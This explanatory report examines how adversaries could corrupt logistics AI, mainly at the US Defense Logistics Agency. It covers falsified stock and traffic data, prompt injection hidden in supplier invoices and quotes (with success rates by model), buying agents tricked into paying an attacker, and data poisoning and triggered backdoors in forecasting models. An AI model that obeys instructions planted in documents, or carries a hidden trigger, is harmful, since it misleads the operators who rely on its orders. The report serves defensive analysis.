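# Risks of relying on AI for logistics decisions when adversaries can corrupt its data or models

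## What logistics decisions does AI make, and what information does it use?

Logistics is the work of getting goods and equipment to the people who need them. It includes estimating demand, buying, storing and moving stock, and keeping machines in repair. Logistics AI is software that uses machine learning or language models to forecast demand, order and allocate goods, route and schedule transport, or plan maintenance. Large retailers have used it for a decade or more. Armed forces started later and are now adopting it quickly, for supplies ranging from boots to weapon parts.

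The software depends on records from other people and machines, such as stock counts, repair logs, delivery dates and price quotes. Someone who can alter those records, or the model that processes them, can change what an organisation buys and where it sends those goods without physical access to a warehouse. The result may look like ordinary bad planning. Three kinds of evidence about this danger support different conclusions: researchers' attacks on test systems, AI errors where nobody intended harm, and confirmed hostile acts.

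The US Defense Logistics Agency (DLA) is a useful case because it has published a good deal about how it plans and buys. It supplies the armed forces with most of their consumable items, including clothing, fuel and repair parts. MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI* (2026) reports that DLA supports $55 billion to $60 billion in supply-chain activity a year.

### The main types of model

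A forecasting model estimates a future quantity, such as next month's demand for a part, from past data. The simplest models use only past values of that quantity. Machine-learning models, such as neural networks and random forests (which average the estimates of many decision trees), combine many variables.

An optimiser uses forecasts, costs and limits to search for the cheapest or most reliable plan, such as how much stock each depot should hold or which route each truck should drive. Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error, usually in a simulator, to choose actions that earn a high score over time. In stock control, the score might fall whenever goods sit unused or run out. A language-model agent is a large language model that can use tools to read a database or an e-mail and then send a message or place an order.

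### One spare part, from repair to delivery

The example here is a hydraulic pump on a Bradley Fighting Vehicle, a tracked US Army troop carrier. The pump and its quantities are invented, but most of the systems around it are real.

AI can help decide when the Army repairs a vehicle. *Data-Driven Sustainment*, an essay by Army lieutenant Collins, describes a programme called Condition-Based Maintenance Plus, which uses sensor readings from vehicles to forecast failures. A warning from such a model triggers a repair during planned downtime, so that a mechanic can replace a pump, for example, before it breaks. The mechanic records the repair in the Global Combat Support System – Army (GCSS-Army), the Army's database for maintenance, supply and finance.

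The unit now wants a replacement, and DLA has to estimate how many pumps the whole force will order. Bella (2026), in *Transforming defense logistics planning*, explains that the agency relies on five statistical methods that each use one variable, such as past demand. Order history can misrepresent demand. If the Army uses ten pumps every week but orders 130 once a quarter, DLA sees four spikes a year instead of steady demand. This is one source of the bullwhip effect, in which swings in orders grow as they pass from retailer to wholesaler to factory. The Army therefore shares its internal consumption data for Bradley parts with DLA. In simulations, the extra data raised forecast accuracy by 8% for fast-moving items, though almost 80% of items showed no improvement. DLA adjusted its July 2025 demand plan for the items that seemed to benefit. In the same month, it restarted a research project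 that combines several forecasting algorithms and a neural network. For the pump, this step produces a forecast of ten a week in the demand plan.

A forecast does not by itself tell anyone when to buy. Planners also need the lead time, the wait between placing an order and receiving the goods. A textbook rule is to reorder when the stock on hand and on order falls to this level:

reorder point = weekly demand × lead time in weeks + safety stock

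If demand is ten pumps a week, the lead time is 26 weeks and the reserve is 40 pumps, the reorder point is 300 pumps. DLA now estimates lead times with a random forest that analysed ten years of procurement history, and Bella expects it to cut the estimation error by 32 days. A 32-day change in the estimate would move the pump's reorder point by about 46 units, so the model can determine when orders go out even though it never places them. In March 2025 DLA changed 165,000 lead times on the model's recommendations.

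Suppose the stock reaches 300 and a purchase request follows. Adarryl Roberts, DLA's chief information officer, describes the agency's optimiser for long-term contracts in *Utilization of Artificial Intelligence (AI) to Illuminate Supply Chain Risk* (2025). The optimiser uses past data and simulations to weigh the risk of buying too many pumps against the lower unit price of a bigger order, and it recommends contract terms. For a single purchase, the agency's Automated One Time Buy programme can ask suppliers for quotes, evaluate them and award the contract. Perry (2025), in *DLA’s Automated One Time Buy Team earns agencywide accolades*, reports over 400,000 requests for quotes and about 151,311 awards in the year to May 2024. The awards totalled $1.086 billion, or roughly $7,200 each.

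Perry does not call the programme AI, and it may well be ordinary rule-based software. Even if it worked correctly, it would buy the wrong number of pumps if the purchase request were based on a corrupted forecast.

DLA also uses models to look for suppliers of counterfeit, substandard or overpriced goods. According to Roberts, the models have analysed 43,000 vendors and identified more than 19,000, about 44%, as potentially high risk. Because that share is so large, a flag presumably prompts a closer look rather than barring a vendor outright.

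The finished pump then travels from the factory to a warehouse and on to the unit. An optimiser at this step would use stock locations, distances, weather and available vehicles, and its output would trigger a picking order and a truck assignment. This part of the example draws on commercial practice. Roberts cites Amazon and Walmart for route optimisation but describes no equivalent already running at DLA.

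When the pump arrives, the unit records the receipt. That entry closes the order, corrects the stock count and adds a row to the procurement history, which can be used to train a later lead-time model. Some weapon parts take two to five years to buy, produce and deliver, Roberts said in the MeriTalk report, so an error in a 2026 forecast may not cause a shortage until 2028 or later.

### Who approves the order

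In decision support, AI recommends an action that a person must approve before it is carried out. This is called having a human in the loop. In automated execution, AI carries out an action without prior human approval. The human is on the loop if someone watches the system and can stop it, and out of the loop if nobody can intervene before the action takes effect.

A planner who checks and approves the pump order is in the loop. A contracting officer who monitors automated awards and can halt them is on the loop. If the system reorders an unmonitored part overnight, the human is out of the loop.

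Real arrangements are harder to classify. DLA's staff overruled the lead-time model in some cases, and Bella mentions exceptions and "countless late night phone calls" before managers would accept the changes. But it is very unlikely that anyone reviewed 165,000 lead times one at a time. People approved them as a batch, which is a much weaker check than approving each change.

The purchasing programme raises the same doubt. Perry reports that manual processing would have needed over 400 additional contracting specialists, which works out at no more than about 380 awards per specialist in a year. The actual team had 30 members, or about 5,000 awards each. They can hardly have examined every award as a specialist would, so they must have mostly maintained the rules and handled problems.

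Under *PART 13* of the Defense Logistics Agency's purchasing regulations, every item is a candidate for automated requests for quotes unless it falls into a listed exception, such as services or goods without a national stock number (the military's catalogue code). The system's controls contain the criteria for excluding items from automated evaluation and award. The head of the contracting activity must approve excluding a particular item or purchase request, and the buying office must record a reason. Much of the senior human approval is therefore for taking purchases out of automation.

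DLA wants even fewer interruptions. In Nextgov's *AI enhances Defense Logistics Agency’s end-to-end operations, CIO says* (2025), Roberts put the volume at about 10,000 automated contract orders a day, evidently a broader count than Perry's. Roberts said the next step is to keep orders automated without sending them to a human for repair. That would be faster, but the orders that drop out of the automated process are also among the few that a person looks at closely.

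### What is in use now

Amazon has used its Supply Chain Optimization Technology to forecast demand for about a decade. Roberts, drawing on Amazon's own account, reports that the company also uses robots to sort and inspect goods, predicts weather to inform driving decisions, and optimises routes for the last leg of delivery. The robots act directly, but Roberts does not say whether an employee approves the forecasts or routes before they take effect. He also does not say whether employees approve routes at Walmart, whose routing software reportedly eliminated 33 million miles of driving in 2023.

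The US Army's clearest current example is Ask Chief, a chatbot that recommends actions. *New Sustainment Readiness and Maintenance AI Expert*, by Vohra, Roland and Lovato, gives its launch date as July 4, 2026, and says it runs on OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.1. It draws on GCSS-Army and other supply data, and on more than 26,000 technical manuals. A commander can ask which missing parts are keeping vehicles out of service and what to do about them. If the missing part is a pump, the chatbot might recommend taking one from prepositioned stock. The paper does not describe the chatbot placing the order itself. *Army Senior Sustainer urges speed, innovation*, a release from the US military's media service, DVIDS, reports that the Army has also deployed a separate chatbot that helps soldiers diagnose and fix faults.

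Predictive logistics, which aims to supply a unit before it asks, is less developed than its advocates' language can suggest. Collins calls applying machine learning to the Army's existing data "the next step". In *Battlefield Algorithm*, DeJesus (2025) proposes adding drone, sensor and satellite data to past consumption records, but the essay argues for adoption and reports no fielded system. DLA's supply chains for food, medicine, clothing and construction are at a similar stage. In April 2026, their commander hoped to be concentrating on more advanced predictive models within a year (DVIDS, *DLA Troop Support begins journey to predictive data with AI integration*, 2026).

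The Pentagon's work on contested logistics, meaning supply under enemy attack, includes both systems that recommend decisions and systems that act. In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon looks to AI, other tech to help tackle contested logistics challenges* (2026), Robert Mantz, the official in charge of the technology portfolio, described planning tools that give a commander data for deciding whether supplies will support the next operation. He also wants uncrewed boats and aircraft to deliver goods, though he spoke of them as a goal. *Can AI help the Marines simplify sustainment in the Pacific?* (Hlad, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps is testing a "logistics decision engine" for a whole theatre of operations, but the name does not make clear whether the engine recommends decisions or acts on them.

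DLA is the difficult case because its officials describe AI as an adviser while the agency automates more and more of its work. Roberts told a conference in February 2026 that AI systems were not yet completely trustworthy and that the aim was a decision enabler, not a decision maker (Mahoney, 2026, *DLA CIO discusses logistics, where AI potential meets reality*). The DLA video *The Human-AI Advantage* (Chada, 2026) also leaves judgment to people, but its description advertises the automation of "millions of acquisition actions". In August, the head of the agency's new transformation centre described AI agents that flag matters for staff as a further step (Goulait, 2026, *Agency Transformation Center to aid AI adoption, modernize operations*). A month later, *‘Digital employees’ are coming to the Defense Logistics Agency* (Konkel, 2026) reported that nearly 200 agentic-AI bots were already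 running autonomously.

These statements may be compatible, because an agent can run autonomously and still do only clerical work, as DLA's older scripted bots do. EIN Presswire's *Bot boost*, a repost of a DLA text, lists notifying suppliers, generating reports and retrieving proof of delivery among the bots' tasks. The most important security question is whether any of the newer agents can commit money or move stock, and neither Goulait nor Mahoney lists the agents' permitted actions. Roberts said in the Defense Logistics Agency's *A conversation with the chief information officer* (2026) that "AI is not going to be doing anything that we're already not doing." This assurance rules out very little, because the agency already issues thousands of automated orders a day.

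### Three places to interfere

An adversary could reach the pump order through the data in use, the training data, or the model and its software.

Falsified input is false data given to a finished model when it is used, including false documents it retrieves. Suppose the warehouse holds 250 pumps, with none on order, and a false entry shows 400. The reorder point is 300, so the order that should go out today waits ten weeks, until the recorded count falls to 300. By then only 150 pumps remain, enough for 15 weeks, and new ones take 26 weeks to arrive. The Army goes without pumps for 11 weeks, although every formula worked as designed. In a 2025 summit speech covered by Nextgov, Roberts said that DLA had focused its AI investment on deterministic models, which return the same output for the same input, because they inspire confidence. But if the count is false, a deterministic model will return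 the same wrong answer every time it is given that count.

DLA already deals with people who lie to it. Roberts describes a supplier who certified parts as American-made while having them manufactured in Turkey, and who pleaded guilty after an investigation that DLA's supplier-risk data helped start. This fraud targeted the buyer rather than a model, but the models depend partly on what suppliers declare.

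Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of data used to train, fine-tune or retrain a model. For the pump, the obvious target is the ten-year procurement history. False delivery dates in it could cause the lead-time model to predict fast deliveries from a slow supplier, and the error would persist until someone retrained the model on clean records. The same false record can affect both this month's plan, as an input, and later predictions, as training data. Ask Chief may be vulnerable to a similar attack, since Vohra and colleagues expect it to improve as it learns from users' inputs, though they do not explain whether this involves retraining.

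Model tampering is an unauthorised change to a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), or to the code and templates that run it. A tampered model could give a wrong forecast for the pump even if every record about the pump were accurate. Exposure to tampering depends on who builds and hosts the software. Ask Chief uses a commercial company's model. Bella proposes that DLA hold a forecasting competition open to outsiders and adopt the winning entry, which would leave the agency relying on its checks of code it did not write.

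Two features of DLA's planning affect all of these routes. First, the planning already contains so much honest error that a modest falsification could go unnoticed. By Bella's figures, simply repeating past demand gives a forecast that is 50% accurate, three points better than the one DLA publishes, and the agency plans adequately for only about 60% of its items. Second, Goulait reports that DLA is moving all its data into one cloud platform, so that staff no longer have to search several systems to find a part. A false pump count that gets into the platform could reach every model that reads from it.

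## How can false data change a logistics decision?

In the pump example, a false stock count delayed an order even though the reorder formula was correct. Logistics AI also depends on sales figures, travel times, ship positions and suppliers' documents. Falsifying any of these can lead a sound model to a bad decision. Researchers have measured the effect well for some kinds of data and hardly at all for others.

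### The single-period stock rule

The simplest case is a shop that buys stock once, for a single weekend. Each unit has a cost, a selling price and a lower resale value if it doesn't sell that weekend. If the shop buys too little, it loses the selling price minus the cost on every missed sale. If it buys too much, it loses the cost minus the resale value on every leftover unit.

Suppose the shop already plans to buy d units and considers one more. It will sell the extra unit only if demand turns out to be greater than d. The expected gain from the extra unit is therefore:

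(price − cost) × P(demand > d) − (cost − resale value) × P(demand ≤ d)

The two probabilities add up to one, so this simplifies to:

(price − cost) − (price − resale value) × P(demand ≤ d)

The shop should keep adding units while this is positive. It should order the smallest quantity d for which:

P(demand ≤ d) ≥ (price − cost) / (price − resale value)

With a price of $10, a cost of $4 and a resale value of $2, the ratio is 6/8, so the shop should buy enough to meet demand on three weekends out of four. If the model forecasts normally distributed demand with an average of 100 units and a standard deviation of 10, the shop should buy 107 units.

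If someone falsifies the sales records so that the forecast average falls to 90, the recommended order becomes 97 units. Real demand still averages 100, so the chance of running out rises from about 24% to about 62%. Expected profit falls by only 2% to 3%, which a shop could easily attribute to a slow month.

An army doesn't sell its pumps, but planners can apply the same rule by using the cost of a shortage in place of the lost profit. That cost is very high for critical parts, so the ratio is close to one and the stock includes a bigger margin. The margin would offset much of the error, but with a ratio of 0.99, the same falsification would still raise the chance of running out about tenfold, from just under 1% to about 8%.

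### Three weeks of false sales

*Adversarial attacks against Bayesian forecasting dynamic models* (Naveiro, 2021) applies this rule to a simulated supermarket. The supermarket's model estimates a trend and a weekly cycle in daily sales and updates both with each new figure. After 70 days, the supermarket has to choose how much of one product to stock for the next Friday to Sunday. With the true sales figures, the rule recommends 136 units.

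The attacker falsifies the last three weeks of sales so that the supermarket will buy too little. The recommendation falls from 136 units to 116, a cut of about 15%. Naveiro describes the attacker's aim as a cut of at least 20%, which would have meant 108 units or fewer.

The supermarket also runs a statistical monitor, which raises an alarm if the model predicts recent sales much worse than an alternative model would. It raised no alarm because the attacker had searched for sales figures that would reduce the order while affecting the monitor as little as possible. The resulting figures declined gradually over three weekends. The model adjusted to each small drop, so the next one never caused a large prediction error.

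Naveiro also tried a more obvious method, making the smallest overall change to the figures that would still reduce the order to 116. This version would have set off the monitor. A small change that breaks a pattern can be easier to detect than a larger one that resembles a plausible trend.

The paper's other example is a yes-or-no decision. A company will buy an advert on a web page if it expects more than about 105 visitors at a given future time, and its forecast from the real data is about 80. An insider adds a few fake visits in each of the last 20 periods. The forecast is for 50 periods ahead, so the model extends the false growth well beyond the fake data, and the company buys the advert. Many logistics decisions are of this type, such as whether to charter an extra aircraft. If the forecast from the real data is already near the threshold, the attacker needs to change very little.

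To carry out these attacks, Naveiro's attacker had to know the model, how the company values each outcome, and all the data the company would receive before deciding. The paper suggests this could be an insider, and it leaves attackers with partial knowledge to later work. It also gives no prices for the supermarket's product, so the cost of the 20 lost units is unknown. The simulation is good evidence that a well-informed insider could get past this monitor, but not that an outsider who can falsify a few delivery records could.

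### Attacks on newer forecasting models

Many newer forecasters are time-series foundation models. Developers train them on large datasets from different fields, and a user can then forecast a new series without retraining the model. This is attractive when an organisation has little past data on an item.

In *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attacked six of these models on eight datasets, three from energy and one each from retail sales, road traffic, weather, cloud computing and births. They left the models unchanged and altered only the recent readings used for each forecast, normally the last 128. They tested one type of attacker who could see inside the model and another who could only submit data and see the resulting forecasts.

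The alterations could be larger than the paper's term "minimal" suggests. The attacker could change between a quarter of the readings and all of them, and the limit on each change ranged from 0.25 to 1 times the variance of the series. On data rescaled to a standard deviation of one, the highest setting would let the attacker move every reading by one standard deviation.

The table shows the average error under attack as a multiple of the normal error, calculated from Zhang and colleagues' results for the two datasets closest to logistics. The researchers did not run the inside-access attack on Chronos and TabPFN-TS, because it does not work with the way those models process numbers.

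| Model | Sales, inside access | Sales, queries only | Traffic, inside access | Traffic, queries only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 46.3 | 5.0 | 28.5 | 2.0 |
| TimeMoE | 1.1 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| UniTS | 2.5 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Moirai | 2.2 | 1.4 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Chronos | – | 1.6 | – | 1.2 |
| TabPFN-TS | – | 3.2 | – | 1.8 |

The 46-fold increase in error is the largest but probably the least useful to an attacker, because planners would notice it. TimesFM's normal error on the sales data was already about 80% of the sales volume, so multiplying it by 46 would make it about 37 times the volume. A planner who normally sells 100 boxes would see a forecast that was wrong by thousands. The smaller increases are more worrying in practice, because an error that grows by 20% to 70% could pass for ordinary bad forecasting, especially at an agency like DLA, whose published forecasts are less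 than 50% accurate.

An attacker who wants to cause a particular mistake has to steer the forecast. Zhang and colleagues also tested this, for example by trying to halve the whole forecast. Using only queries, the attack moved the forecasts of TimesFM, TimeMoE and TabPFN-TS roughly 60% to 70% of the way to the target, on average over the datasets. A forecast of 100 pumps would fall to about 65 to 70 instead of the intended 50. Moirai's forecasts moved only 16% of the way, and those of UniTS and Chronos moved further from the target. The choice of model therefore matters a great deal, and the most accurate model isn't necessarily the safest. TimesFM was among the best forecasters on clean data but by far the most fragile under the inside-access attack.

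The most recent readings influenced the result most, which helps an attacker who can falsify this week's records but not archived ones. The need for inside access to the model is also less of a barrier than it sounds, because the researchers used publicly released versions of all six models. An outsider who learned which one a company used could practise on a private copy, but would still need to know something about the company's data.

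In *INTARG*, Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues (2026) studied attacks on streaming forecasts, where new readings arrive continuously and the attacker cannot wait to see the full history. A neural network predicted the next reading of household electricity use. One dataset had about two million minute-by-minute readings from a single household, and the other covered 25 houses in Austin, Texas. The attacker knew the model and altered fewer than 10% of the readings, by at most 0.05 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1.

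The main result is that the new attack caused forecast errors up to 2.42 times as large as those from an earlier attack, which chose its moments without regard to the model's uncertainty. This ratio doesn't measure how much worse the forecast was than one made from unaltered data. In one test on the Austin houses, with the smallest alterations, the errors were about 0.24 for the new attack and 0.10 for the earlier one.

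Part of the gap may arise because the attack acts when the model's prediction interval, the range in which the true value should fall, is unusually wide. The paper treats a wide interval as a sign of confidence, but it also gives the usual interpretation, that intervals widen in noisy periods. Those moments would be hard to forecast even without an attack, and the researchers measured the error only at the moments attacked.

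Electricity use is also a poor stand-in for spare parts. A household meter produces a reading every minute, while a unit may order a part four times a year. A slow false trend would be harder to hide in so few records, but one false order added to those four would make up a fifth of the year's data. The power studies don't show which effect is stronger. Unlike Naveiro, neither Zhang and colleagues nor Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues followed the bad forecast through to an order.

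### False traffic reports

A routing program usually compares the expected travel times on different roads and picks the fastest route. False data showing delays on a good road can therefore send a truck onto a worse one. If many drivers rely on the same data, they also create real congestion on the road they switch to.

Eghtesad, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Assessing False-Data Injection Attacks on Transportation Networks*, simulated this on a standard model of the roads in Sioux Falls, with 24 junctions and 76 road links. The travel time on each road depends on how many vehicles are using it:

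travel time = free-flow time × (1 + b × (vehicles / capacity)^k)

The constants b and k describe how quickly traffic slows as a road fills. Suppose that road A takes 30 minutes and road B takes 40 when empty. A false report of a 15-minute delay on A makes B look faster, so drivers switch. If this puts B at 1.5 times its capacity, then with the common textbook values b = 0.15 and k = 4, the trip on B takes about 70 minutes, 40 minutes longer than the trip on A when empty.

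Eghtesad and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an attacker in a simulation where vehicles recalculate their fastest route at every junction. The attacker can only add false delays to the reported travel times, up to a fixed total at each step. One program divided this total among four parts of the city, and four others divided their shares among individual roads. The best attack increased drivers' total travel time by 50%.

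Cruder attacks sometimes reduced the total travel time. Drivers who each choose their own fastest route tend to crowd the same roads, and a false delay on a busy road can spread them out. An attacker who wants to cause serious delay needs good information about the traffic, and the simulated attacker knew the road network, every trip and the current position of every vehicle.

The 50% is also an average for a whole city in which everyone trusts the false reports. A delivery company with a few dozen trucks would suffer from the bad routes, but its trucks alone would create little of the congestion that caused much of the loss. A long military convoy on a few narrow roads might be closer to the simulation.

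False reports have fooled a real navigation service at least once. Eghtesad and colleagues cite a demonstration in which Simon Weckert pulled a wagon with 99 smartphones along a street. Google Maps marked the street as heavily congested and suggested other routes to drivers. The service infers traffic from the movement of phones, so Weckert could fool it without breaking into anything.

### False positions and arrival times

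Arrival estimates depend on position in a similarly direct way. In its simplest form, the estimate is:

arrival time = current time + remaining distance / expected speed

A ship travelling at 15 knots, 600 nautical miles from port, should arrive in 40 hours. If its reported position is 150 nautical miles too far out, the estimate becomes 50 hours. The port may then give its berth to another ship, and the trucks for its cargo may come ten hours late. If the false position is too close to port, trucks and dock workers arrive early and wait. A machine-learning model would also use weather, past voyages and queues at the port, but its estimate would still depend on the ship's position.

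False data about a ship's position can arise in two ways, and both have happened to real ships. The first is a counterfeit satellite navigation signal. A receiver works out its location from the timing of radio signals, so a counterfeit can make it compute the wrong place. This can mislead the crew and also everyone who receives the ship's broadcasts, since ships transmit their identity, position, course and speed by radio through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), and tracking companies collect these transmissions. The second is a forged AIS message, which misleads only the people and programs that receive it and leaves the crew's own instruments correct.

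Forged AIS messages about one ship can also distort predictions for others. A model that estimates waiting times by counting vessels near a port would count invented vessels too, and predict delays for every real ship on its way there. On land, some tracking software records a delivery when a truck's reported position enters the depot. A false position could close an order before the goods arrived, so the stock count would include pumps still on the road.

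### Instructions hidden in business documents

Language-model agents add another risk because they read text that outsiders write. In prompt injection, an attacker places text in material the model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. This works because the model receives its operator's instructions and the supplier's document as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. Suppliers routinely send buyers invoices, quotes, e-mails and shipping manifests, so a hostile supplier can attempt this without access to the buyer's computers.

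In *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026) tested five language models on six industrial paperwork tasks, using made-up documents and asking for structured records that other software could use. For procurement, the models extracted data from a supplier's quote. For customs, they read a shipping manifest, assigned tariff codes and flagged restricted substances. For maintenance, they turned sensor logs and a technician's notes into a work order. Instructions planted in the documents told the models to ignore part of the task, omit or change a fact, break the required format or leak confidential information.

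Of 3,000 attempted attacks, 65.1% succeeded. The success rate was 62.8% for procurement, 59.0% for customs and 64.0% for maintenance. It varied much more between models: 89.7% against Qwen2.5-7B, 55.8% against GPT-4o and 10.7% against a Claude Sonnet model. The paper gives the Sonnet model's version as 4.6 in one place and 5 in another.

The average success rate overstates what a supplier could achieve. In half the attempts, the researchers added the instruction to the operator's own prompt, which a supplier normally can't reach. When they hid it in the document, the success rate was 57.0%. Four of the five models also date from 2024 or earlier. A program scored the attempts by searching each output for signs of the planted text, so it may have counted as successes some outputs that repeated the text in a warning.

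Instructions to change a fact succeeded in 74% of procurement attempts and 97% of maintenance attempts, while instructions to ignore part of the task succeeded in 36% to 58%. The Claude model never obeyed an instruction to ignore part of the task, but it accepted a changed fact 45% of the time. Watson and colleagues suggest that a request to correct a figure looks like ordinary work. If so, better resistance to suspicious commands will not solve the problem. A dishonest supplier could also put a false delivery date in the quote without adding any instruction, and a model that copied the date would be doing what its operator asked.

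### Would an agent place the wrong order?

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) tested something closer to a purchasing decision and found much lower success rates. It tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 21 scenarios. The attacker was another language model, which had up to 15 attempts in each trial and could read the replies to its earlier attempts.

In the restocking scenario, the attacker controlled the content of an invoice and succeeded if the model ordered more than 10,000 units of any item. This happened in none of the 45 trials. In the shipping scenario, the attacker controlled the handling notes and tried to send a particular parcel to a false address, which worked in 1 of 45 trials. When the model assessed suppliers, the attacker controlled one answer in a questionnaire and obtained a good security score for a chosen supplier in 7 of 45 trials,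 all 7 against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Zero successes out of 45 is encouraging, but the true success rate could still be nearly 8% at the usual 95% confidence level. The restocking test also counted an attack as successful only if it led to an absurdly large order. An invoice that caused the model to order 400 units instead of 200 would have counted as a failed attack, even though an attacker who wants to stay unnoticed would prefer that smaller increase.

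Repeated attempts also raised the success rate. Across all 21 scenarios, the first attempt succeeded in at most 1% of trials against any model, but 11.4% of all trials succeeded within 15 attempts. A supplier who sends an invoice every week has many chances to try. However, the supplier may not see how the model responded, which seems to matter. In a smaller test on three scenarios, attackers who could see earlier replies succeeded in 13 of 36 trials, while attackers who could not see them succeeded in none.

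The 62.8% and zero results are less contradictory than they appear, because Watson and colleagues used mostly older models and counted any planted change in a record, while Jain and colleagues used newer models and counted only an extreme order. Together, the studies suggest that current models are likely to refuse an outrageous request in an invoice but may still accept a wrong detail. Neither study connected a model to a working order system.

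A plain document can also succeed where a more elaborate one fails. *Render Before Reading* (2026) describes an ordinary-looking invoice with the attacker's request at the end. In one task, the invoice was tested on four models that human attackers had targeted. It worked on all four when they read it as text and on three when they read it as an image. It also worked on Claude Opus 4.7, which often resisted more elaborate messages that claimed special authority.

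*Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (2026) reports 33 weaknesses in three platforms in commercial use. In one test attack, a seller's description of its service contained a false compliance notice, and the buying agent sent the customer's payment to the attacker's account. Several commercial models made the payment, while others, including the small Claude 3 Haiku, refused. The payment had valid signatures and left a normal-looking record.

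*Whispers of Wealth* (2026) describes a similar gap in Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which uses digital signatures to secure purchases by AI agents. A seller hides an instruction in a product description so that the agent ranks that product first. The signatures remain valid because they protect the order from later changes, and the attack happens before the agent decides what to order.

Sellers can also influence an AI agent with ordinary lies. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market for restaurants and building contractors, some sellers used prompt injection and others invented awards or customer reviews. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted, although the strongest injection had some effect on Gemini. GPT-4o and two small open models often sent all their payments to the sellers that used injection. False awards and reviews also increased what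 the small models paid.

In the same simulation, agents accepted the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and almost never chose the third. This is an ordinary AI error, but a hostile supplier could exploit it by answering first, without giving any false information.

In a larger system, one agent may read a document and another may place the order. Logistics Viewpoints' *Secure by Design*, a trade article without measurements, warns that a purchasing agent could act on false costs, or a routing agent on false capacity figures, because each trusts the messages it receives from other agents. For the pump, hostile text in a supplier's quote might lead one agent to record a lead time of 8 weeks instead of 26. The reorder point would fall from 300 pumps to 120. A second agent, which sees only the number in the database and not the hostile text,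 would then wait to reorder until 120 pumps were left. Those would last 12 weeks, and the Army would have no pumps for the remaining 14 weeks of the real lead time.

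## How can training data or the model itself be corrupted?

An attacker can corrupt a model's training data so that the model learns errors, such as wrong lead times. Correcting the database alone does not remove errors the model has already learned. An attacker with access to the finished model or the software around it can instead change those directly.

### Choosing records for someone else to train on

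Training searches for the parameters, such as a neural network's weights, that give the smallest error on the training records. An attacker who can't change the parameters directly can still influence them by changing the records, which is called data poisoning. The attacker chooses false records, the victim trains on them as usual, and the attack succeeds if the resulting model behaves as the attacker intended.

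Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026), in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, write this out for a simple model that estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. Despite its name, logistic regression has no special connection with logistics, but a buyer could use it to predict whether a supplier will deliver late. In slightly simplified notation, the two levels are:

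attacker: choose P to maximise L(D, β̂)

victim: β̂ = the β that minimises L(D + P, β) + λ‖β‖²

D is the set of genuine records, P is the set of false ones, β stands for the model's parameters, and L is the total prediction error. The last term penalizes large parameter values, which discourages the model from fitting its training data too closely. The victim trains on D and P together without knowing which records are false, while the attacker cares only about the error on D.

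An average is a very simple trained model, since it is the single number with the smallest total squared error. Suppose a buyer estimates the pump's lead time as the average of 20 genuine deliveries, which took 26 weeks on average. The attacker adds n false deliveries of 8 weeks each. The new estimate is:

(20 × 26 + n × 8) / (20 + n)

Five false deliveries reduce the estimate to 22.4 weeks and the reorder point from 300 pumps to 264. Those pumps would last just over 26 weeks, so the reserve would cover the whole error. With ten false deliveries, the estimate falls to 20 weeks and the reorder point to 240, so the Army would have no pumps for two weeks.

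The calculation is much harder for a larger model, because the attacker has to retrain it to measure the effect of each change to the records. Attackers therefore usually work on a stand-in model and accept a good attack instead of the best one. Costa and colleagues had difficulty proving that an attack was the best possible even for logistic regression, but attacks from a simpler search still reduced accuracy on most of their eight datasets.

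### Worse at everything, or wrong about one thing

*Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (2025) distinguishes attacks that undermine a model's general performance from attacks that cause specific behaviour on some of its inputs. The formula above describes the first kind. Such an attack on DLA's lead-time model would make estimates worse for many items at once. This would be disruptive, but planners would see that deliveries didn't match the new estimates and could go back to the old estimates.

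A targeted error affects only the items the attacker cares about. DLA's random forest is plausibly vulnerable to this because each of its decision trees sorts past purchases into groups and predicts from the purchases in the matching group. False records about one supplier's pumps could change the estimate for those pumps and leave most others alone. The average accuracy over 165,000 items would hardly change, but anyone who compared the estimate for those pumps with their actual deliveries would find the problem.

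Targeted poisoning can work on models that predict quantities as well as on those that sort things into categories. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026) describes a 2018 research attack that misdirected models for warfarin, a blood-thinning drug, through small, targeted changes to the data.

A backdoor is harder to find because the planted behaviour appears only in response to a chosen input, called the trigger. Someone could check the pump's estimate every week and see nothing wrong until the week the attacker used the trigger to make it fail.

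### The fuel order that halves the ammunition

*Zero-Day Delivery*, a 2024 law-journal note by Mohr, describes a hypothetical attack on a model that allocates military supplies. The attacker corrupts the training data so that the model learns to halve the ammunition sent to US Indo-Pacific Command when US European Command orders 10,000 gallons of fuel. The model allocates supplies normally until that fuel order arrives, and then the Pacific command runs short of ammunition.

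An ordinary accuracy test could easily miss a trigger that makes the model halve a shipment. Testers usually hold back some past records, compare the model's predictions with them and average the errors. If the trigger is present in five of 100,000 test orders, halving those shipments adds an error of 50% to each, which raises the average error by 0.0025 percentage points. If the trigger is absent from the test records, the average doesn't change.

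The test can also favour a backdoored model if the testers use held-back records from the same poisoned dataset. Some of those records may list a halved shipment as the correct answer. The backdoored model would predict that answer and so score slightly better than a clean model.

Mohr's example depends on conditions that favour the attacker. The model must use European fuel orders when it allocates Pacific ammunition, so a model that saw only Pacific data could not contain this backdoor. The attacker must also cause the trigger or wait for it. An order for exactly 10,000 gallons sounds common enough to occur by chance, which could expose the backdoor years before the attacker needed it. A more unusual trigger would be less likely to occur by accident, but someone would then have to place an unusual order. Mohr also expects a person would have to confirm the movement of supplies.

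An attacker could benefit from planting a backdoor long before a war. Hershkovitz points out that the backdoor can lie dormant until a crisis, while the defenders remain unsure whether their model is clean.

### BackTime: a backdoor in a forecast

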